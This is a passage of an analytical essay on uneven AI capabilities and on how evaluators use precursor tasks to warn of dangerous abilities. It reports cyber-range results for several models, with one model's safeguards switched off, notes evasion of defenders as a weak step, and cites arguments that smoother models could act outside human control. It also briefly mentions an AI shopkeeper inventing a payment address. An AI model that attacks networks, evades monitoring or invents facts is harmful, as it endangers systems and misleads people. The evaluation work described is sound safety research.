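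Automated research could close the gaps only if people or AI agents found the weak skills and worked out how to train them. That takes research judgement, and OpenAI's staff were still criticising their agents' judgement this autumn. But one researcher whom OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas over the agents would last, according to The Rundown AI.

### One fix at a time

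So far, many improvements have come from work on a particular weakness. Mollick calls the one problem that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient", a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. AI companies concentrate on such problems, and progress can jump when they solve one. For example, AI could summarise a book well long before it could turn the summary into attractive slides, because it had to build each slide by writing code. When Google's image generator became good enough in late 2025, Google's software could draw each slide as a picture instead. The fix was specific to images, but it helped with presentations, documents and visual communication in general.

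A small remaining weakness can also matter a great deal. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with the right prompts and support, took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on medical questions. The same work would have taken people about 12 years. But the model couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1% of the errors, yet a person still had to deal with them.

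If fixes stay this specific, the speed of convergence depends on how many important weaknesses there are and how easily developers can find them. With more general progress, the number of weaknesses would matter much less. In practice, specific fixes and general progress occur together, as in forecasting.

### Forecasting catches up

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, which are programs that use language models to predict events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 means equally good:

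| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap shrank dramatically, from an average of about 14 points over the first four seasons to 0.26, which could easily be chance. The usual summary, that it shrank from 20 points in about a year, starts from the second quarter of 2025, the bots' worst season. Models surely didn't get worse at forecasting over the preceding months, so the scores must depend a lot on each season's questions and forecasters.

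Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Other evidence also suggests that AI is catching up. The team behind ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records), announced in July 2026 that the best AI had probably drawn level with them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, so he has an interest in the result, but a year earlier he had written that the models couldn't compete.

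General progress in AI probably explains much of the improvement in forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the leading bots are specialised systems from start-ups, but that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. If the improvement had come only from specialised work, the general models would be much further behind.

Forecasting also seemed to depend on judgement, so the bots' success at it weakens the case for expecting judgement to stay human. But forecasting is an unusual kind of judgement because events eventually show which forecasts were right. Alexander doesn't yet know how well the bots' success will carry over to less traditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Those forecasts are much harder to score because we only see what happens after one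 of the two election results.

### Where older weak spots stand now

Toner illustrated jaggedness with several failures. The best models of 2024 got about half the questions right on the science test GPQA, but had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop. Claude didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost.

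Some of the best-known weak spots have since gone, while others have barely moved:

| Weakness | In 2024 or 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the r's in "strawberry" | Frequent errors | De Neufville counts it as solved |
| Forecasting | Far behind professionals | About level |
| Reading clocks | 13.3% correct | 66.7%, compared with about 90% for people |
| Following lines in a picture | Trouble counting crossings | Six models scored zero at listing the curves that one curve crosses |
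| Storing new memories | GPT-5 scored zero | Notes and added software help within a task |
| Running a business | Claude ran a shop badly | A promising plan from Claude Fable 5.2, which it didn't carry out |

The tasks in a row aren't always the same. In the row on lines, listing every curve in order is harder than counting one or two crossings, so models may have improved somewhat. Still, the row shows that a basic visual weakness persisted through two years of rapid improvement elsewhere, including near-perfect scores on GPQA.

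Lists like this are also biased in both directions. They contain weaknesses famous enough for developers to hear about, and developers probably fix those first. But critics replace each weakness that disappears with a new one, so there will be a new list every year even if the total number of weaknesses is shrinking. Testing models and a group of people on the same set of ordinary tasks every year would give a much better answer.

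### Gaps in taste and judgement

By November 2026, the weaknesses that Mollick, an experienced user, noticed in AI had become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He calls it "Jagged AGI" and says the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or invented facts.

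In one test, he asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, for which he could find no public instructions. Fable worked out how to control the lights, knob and joystick from the code of two existing apps, and wrote six playable games on the first try. He also asked it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

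Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. Fable estimated the plan's chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped before launch, partly because he worried that customers would pay for something poor, so the test can't show whether Fable could run the business.

The gaps in taste appeared when Fable recreated a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick had asked for something fun, but Fable's first version was an accurate, joyless fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, it made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. Fable could fix each problem within minutes, but it didn't notice any of them on its own.

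Mollick isn't sure whether this was bad taste, a vague request or a weakness of the AI. A human designer with the same short brief might have got it wrong too, though a good one would probably have asked questions first. Stephen Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the results convincing but couldn't afford to test the model. These are one person's trials on tasks he picked. They leave out most of what Toner had in mind because Mollick's definition of AGI excludes physical work and dealing with other people.

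The claim that models no longer make simple errors is also too broad. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same family, got almost everything wrong on the visual exam that people found easy. Mollick's tests mostly covered research, writing and code, where the remaining problems do seem to be ones that no program can easily check, which is roughly what one would expect from Toner's argument. Coey would answer that nobody has shown that models can't solve such problems, only that they are taking longer to solve.

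### Filling gaps without changing the model

Users don't have to wait for a single model that is good at everything. Tools can make up for some weaknesses, as image-processing code partly did for Claude Fable 5 on that visual exam. Other models can make up for more if they have different weaknesses.

Mathur and colleagues tried several combinations of models on their test of scientific ideas. The simplest was a router, which sent each question to the model that had scored highest in that field. It matched or beat the best single model in every field, but this means very little, because the same scores determined which model got the questions, so the router could hardly have done worse. A fair test would choose the model for each field using one set of questions and score the router on another.

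The brainstorming results are more informative. For each new idea, the software picked one of the five best models at random and showed it all the earlier ideas. This team outperformed every model working alone. A team of the best model from each of five companies did not, even though its members were presumably more varied. In the most successful set-up, all five top models proposed an idea at every step and another model chose the most promising one. This set-up uses about five times as much computation, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts to choose from.

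Adding weaker members can make a team perform worse. In the Metaculus comparison, the ten best bots were almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind. Combining models also can't supply a skill that they all lack, such as following a curve through a tangle.

For those skills, the missing member may be a person. Toner expects such partnerships to stay useful for quite a long time, and Coey describes their value with a simple model. A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of how well each one goes, so one bad result spoils the whole. If splitting up the work costs nothing, the best possible output is

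∏ max(q_i^H, q_i^AI),

where q_i^H and q_i^AI are how well the person and the AI do task i. Here is an invented job with three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| AI | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Best for each task | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The AI is worse than the person at the whole job, yet the two together do far better than either alone. If nobody can separate tasks 2 and 3, the person has to do both and the output drops to 0.63. Coey therefore expects companies to reorganise jobs into pieces that are easier to hand over, which would reduce the effect of AI's gaps without closing them.

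Dividing work between people and AI depends on knowing in advance which will do each task better. The consultants who followed GPT-4's advice on the brand case didn't know. Coey suggests that AI could decide when to call in a person, but even the forecasters that used ratings on 18 scales made many mistakes on new benchmarks. An AI that assigned tasks with similar accuracy would give some of them to whichever would do them worse.

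## What uneven skills mean for early warnings of dangerous capabilities

An employer who misjudges what a model can do usually loses some work, but misjudging whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon is more serious. Developers and governments want to know when a model is close to such an ability, but a realistic test may be slow, expensive or harmful. They can instead test a precursor task, an easier one that they expect models to manage first.

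If every model with the dangerous ability can also do the precursor, then a model that fails the precursor doesn't have the ability, and evaluators can skip the costly tests. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous ability, so a pass is a reason to test more closely and prepare safeguards. The precursor also has to appear well before the dangerous ability, since a month's warning leaves little time to act.

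This depends on models learning easier skills first. Suppose that 5% of new models have a dangerous ability and that half of the harmless ones fail the precursor test. If only 2% of the dangerous models fail it too, a failure lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 0.2%. If 30% of the dangerous models fail it, the chance only drops to 3%, so the evaluators have learned little.

### Two ways a precursor can mislead

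Targeted training can improve a hard skill while the easier skill that evaluators chose as its precursor stays weak. In the transfer experiments, practice in one subject usually improved that subject the most, so a model could practise the hard task without ever learning the precursor. For example, evaluators might treat reading a network diagram as a precursor to attacking the network, because human engineers learn to read diagrams early. Models that can't trace a line through a tangle of others could fail that test for years and still get all the information they need for the attack from text.

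A model can also pass the precursor but lack some other skill that the harm requires. Take a task with five steps, all of which have to succeed. If a model manages four of the steps 95% of the time and the fifth 20% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.20 ≈ 0.16. Improving different steps has very different effects:

| | Four strong steps | Weak step | Whole task |
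|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 20% | 16% |
| Strong steps improve | 99% | 20% | 19% |
| Weak step improves | 95% | 90% | 73% |

An evaluator who tests only the four strong steps sees no change between the first row and the last, even though the model has become more than four times as likely to succeed at the whole task. Improvement in the one weak step can therefore look like a sudden jump in overall capability. If the model were equally good at all five steps, every step would have to improve from about 70% to 94% to produce the same rise from 16% to 73%, and testing any one of them would reveal the change.

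The 16% success rate isn't very reassuring either. Someone who could make ten independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who could do the weak step themselves would have an 81% chance of succeeding on the first try.

Mollick calls such weak steps bottlenecks. In One Useful Thing, he advises watching them instead of benchmarks, and he expects little warning before a model overcomes one. He was writing about office work, but the same arithmetic applies to an attack. His two remarks are in tension, because evaluators who measure a bottleneck may see the success rate on that step rise from 20% to 90% over several versions of a model. The improvement would come without warning only if nobody measured the step or if the fix arrived all at once, as it did when a better image generator improved AI's slides.

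### When easy problems come first

Some theoretical work suggests that models learn easier skills first, at least within one kind of problem. In their ICML paper *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a simple task. The model gets a starting state and a list of L moves, and has to work out the final state. It already knows what each move does, so it only has to learn to pick the right one at each step. It earns a reward only if the final state is correct.

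If the model gets each step right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with a probability of roughly p^L. The strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to

p^L · (1 − p).

With p = 0.9, the model solves 59% of five-step problems, 21% of fifteen-step problems and under 1% of forty-five-step problems. The short problems therefore do most of the teaching at first. They raise p, which makes the fifteen-step problems learnable, and those in turn help with the longest ones. (In the full theory, p is also lower for longer problems.)

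This works well if difficulty rises smoothly. If the next problems are many times longer, p has to get very close to 1 before the model can solve any of them. By then 1 − p is tiny, so the model learns almost nothing more from the short problems. It makes no visible progress on the longer problems for a long time, then masters them quickly.

Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained small Qwen models to multiply. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers still got every problem wrong after 1,000 updates. When trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths roughly in order and made some progress even on nine-digit problems. It never got a nine-digit problem right when the mixture included only three, six and nine digits.

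Three-digit multiplication comes before nine-digit multiplication in both cases, so it would be a valid precursor. But an evaluator can't tell from a plateau whether it is about to end or will last forever. A model that has passed the precursor and then shown no progress for months might be very close to the dangerous ability or nowhere near it.

The theory covers only problems that differ in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems may also need rarer skills or arise in quite different settings. The results therefore give more support for using a shorter version of the dangerous task as a precursor than for using a different task that people find easier.

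### Whole attacks on simulated networks

In cybersecurity, evaluators have tested real models on both separate skills and complete attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

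The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. The institute points out that even expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps together. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole range in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it.

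The institute's later reports give these results for complete attacks:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
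| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which notes that a later version of the same model can change the estimate of what AI can do. The difference between three and six successes out of ten could easily be due to chance. Still, the newer version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to do. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double the overall success rate from 30% to 60%. Few tests of single skills are large enough to detect such a small improvement per step.

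The two older ranges were weakly defended and had a planted route for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no such route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). As one would expect, a model beat a weak network before any model beat a hardened one, but the two results came less than eight months apart. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The gap may have been even shorter, because the published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models.

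The success rate on Zero Energy also rose from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Counting only complete attacks may exaggerate the jump, because a model that gets stuck on the last step scores the same as one that gets stuck on the first. The average number of steps completed, which the institute reported for The Last Ones, would show how close the older model came to finishing.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the model had its cyber safeguards switched off, faced no security team and got a head start from a setup error. These are good reasons not to expect the same success against a real company. They matter less for comparing the three models, provided they all had the same advantages.

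### When evaluators predict the order

The security company Irregular checked more directly whether success follows expected difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, which the company had sorted by predicted difficulty. It also tested complete multi-stage scenarios and separate skills:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
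| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Complete scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Skill: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Skill: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Skill: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The predictions were right about the elite challenges, but GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the three groups below that level. Anyone waiting for it to master the easy challenges before worrying about the hard ones would have had no warning. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the easy group but still solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. The difference between hard and medium could be chance, since the 226 challenges are split among four groups, and some labels may be wrong. But evaluators also have to rely on predictions when they choose a precursor, so similar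 errors could undermine their early warnings.

GPT-6 Astra completed more than twice as many scenarios as its predecessor, although its scores on separate skills rose by at most 15 points. This can easily happen when finishing a scenario requires succeeding at every step. In a scenario with ten equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 88% to 95% would increase the chance of finishing from about 28% to 60%.

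Evasion stands out because it didn't improve. It may be a bottleneck for attacks on networks whose owners are watching for intruders. A range without defenders doesn't test evasion, so its results could make a model look more dangerous than it is today. They also wouldn't show a sudden improvement in evasion.

### Hacking skill from general progress

A model can become good at hacking without being trained to hack. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks and attributes the model's hacking abilities to its training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously.

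This is plausible, since someone who understands how a program works is more likely to see how it might fail. It also fits the strong correlations between benchmark scores, and makes it less likely that a model would become dangerously good at hacking while still poor at general coding. Tests of general coding ability may therefore give a useful early warning for hacking. They would probably be less useful for dangers that depend on rarer knowledge, such as laboratory technique.

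A model can improve overall and still lag at one step of a dangerous task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, because an attacker needs to do both. On a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

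It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just launched a programme worth up to $100 million to look for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that its developers had already searched with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were very good at finding flaws.

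Exploitation therefore seems to have been the weak step. An evaluator who had chosen finding flaws as the precursor would have seen models reach it well before Mythos Preview, and might have stopped taking the warning seriously when no wave of attacks followed. Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

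### Whether a smoother model is safer

Morris and colleagues give arguments both for and against the idea that a model with fewer strange weaknesses would be safer. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field but little common sense has what they call the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. It might cause accidents by pursuing a narrowly defined goal without foreseeing the consequences, and people might also misuse that skill.

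A very jagged model may be unable to carry out a complex plan without people to cover for its weaknesses. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, specialist knowledge and practical skills. Morris and colleagues argue that a model with more even skills could therefore pose a greater risk of acting outside human control. They also expect a higher capability floor (the level a model reaches even on its weakest skills) to make new dangerous spikes more likely.

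The five-step task supports the argument about complex plans. The uneven model's average success per step is 80%, but it completes the whole task only 16% of the time. An even model with the same average would complete it 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, about twice as often. For a harm that takes only one skill, the uneven model does better on four of the five steps, where it succeeds 95% of the time compared with the even model's 80%.

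So the two arguments can both be right about different dangers. Morris and colleagues call for research on how jaggedness relates to actual risk, and until that research is done, the jaggedness index J will be hard to use as an alarm. They suggest that large changes in J may be an early sign of safety problems, but J falls when a model improves at its weakest step and rises when it gains a new superhuman skill, and either change could make the model more dangerous.

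A model's weaknesses also protect people only as long as nobody else can supply the missing skill. A criminal may already have it, or a second model may. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model built on another model's progress in breaking into a system, which saved time and money.

### Tests that would catch a repaired weakness

Evaluators should test the whole dangerous task in a safe simulation wherever they can, and record how far the model gets as well as whether it finishes. This shows what the model can do now. They should also test each step separately to see whether a single weakness is all that keeps the model from finishing.

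A third test would give more warning than either of these. Evaluators could complete the weak step themselves, or have another model do it, and measure how often the tested model completes the rest. In the five-step example, this raises success from 16% to 81%, which shows that the model would need to improve at only one step to become dangerous. The test also directly measures what the model could do for a person who already has the missing skill.

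Evaluators can use earlier models to check whether a precursor works. If it does, those models should have passed it before the dangerous task, or before a harmless task of similar difficulty, and by a fairly consistent margin. The jump on Zero Energy is a reason to plan for a shorter margin than the one seen in past models.

The tests also have to leave room for scores to rise. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the AI Security Institute's tests of separate cyber skills on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. On the ranges, the institute allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. A tight limit makes it easier to compare models over the years but understates what a well-funded attacker could do. RAND recommends adding active defenders, which models would have to evade, and the institute plans to do so. Evaluators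 should repeat the tests when a developer updates a model or gives it new tools, since either change could improve the model at a step where it was weak.

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues wrote that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focus on detecting spikes in particular dangerous skills, such as cyberattacks or help with chemical and biological weapons. They recommend also tracking the general capability floor, meaning how well a model does at its weakest skills. This makes sense for complex attacks, because being weak at one step can make the whole attack fail.

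OpenAI's framework does at least define its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", by a complete result. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out this level. That is a sensible way to treat uncertain evidence, because the company doesn't wait for a model to pass every test before taking the risk seriously.

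The definition does not specify how hardened a target must be. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, and Irregular found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. But it broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, which the AI Security Institute considers support for the "Critical" rating. Someone who looked only at the elite challenges could have concluded that the model was below the threshold.
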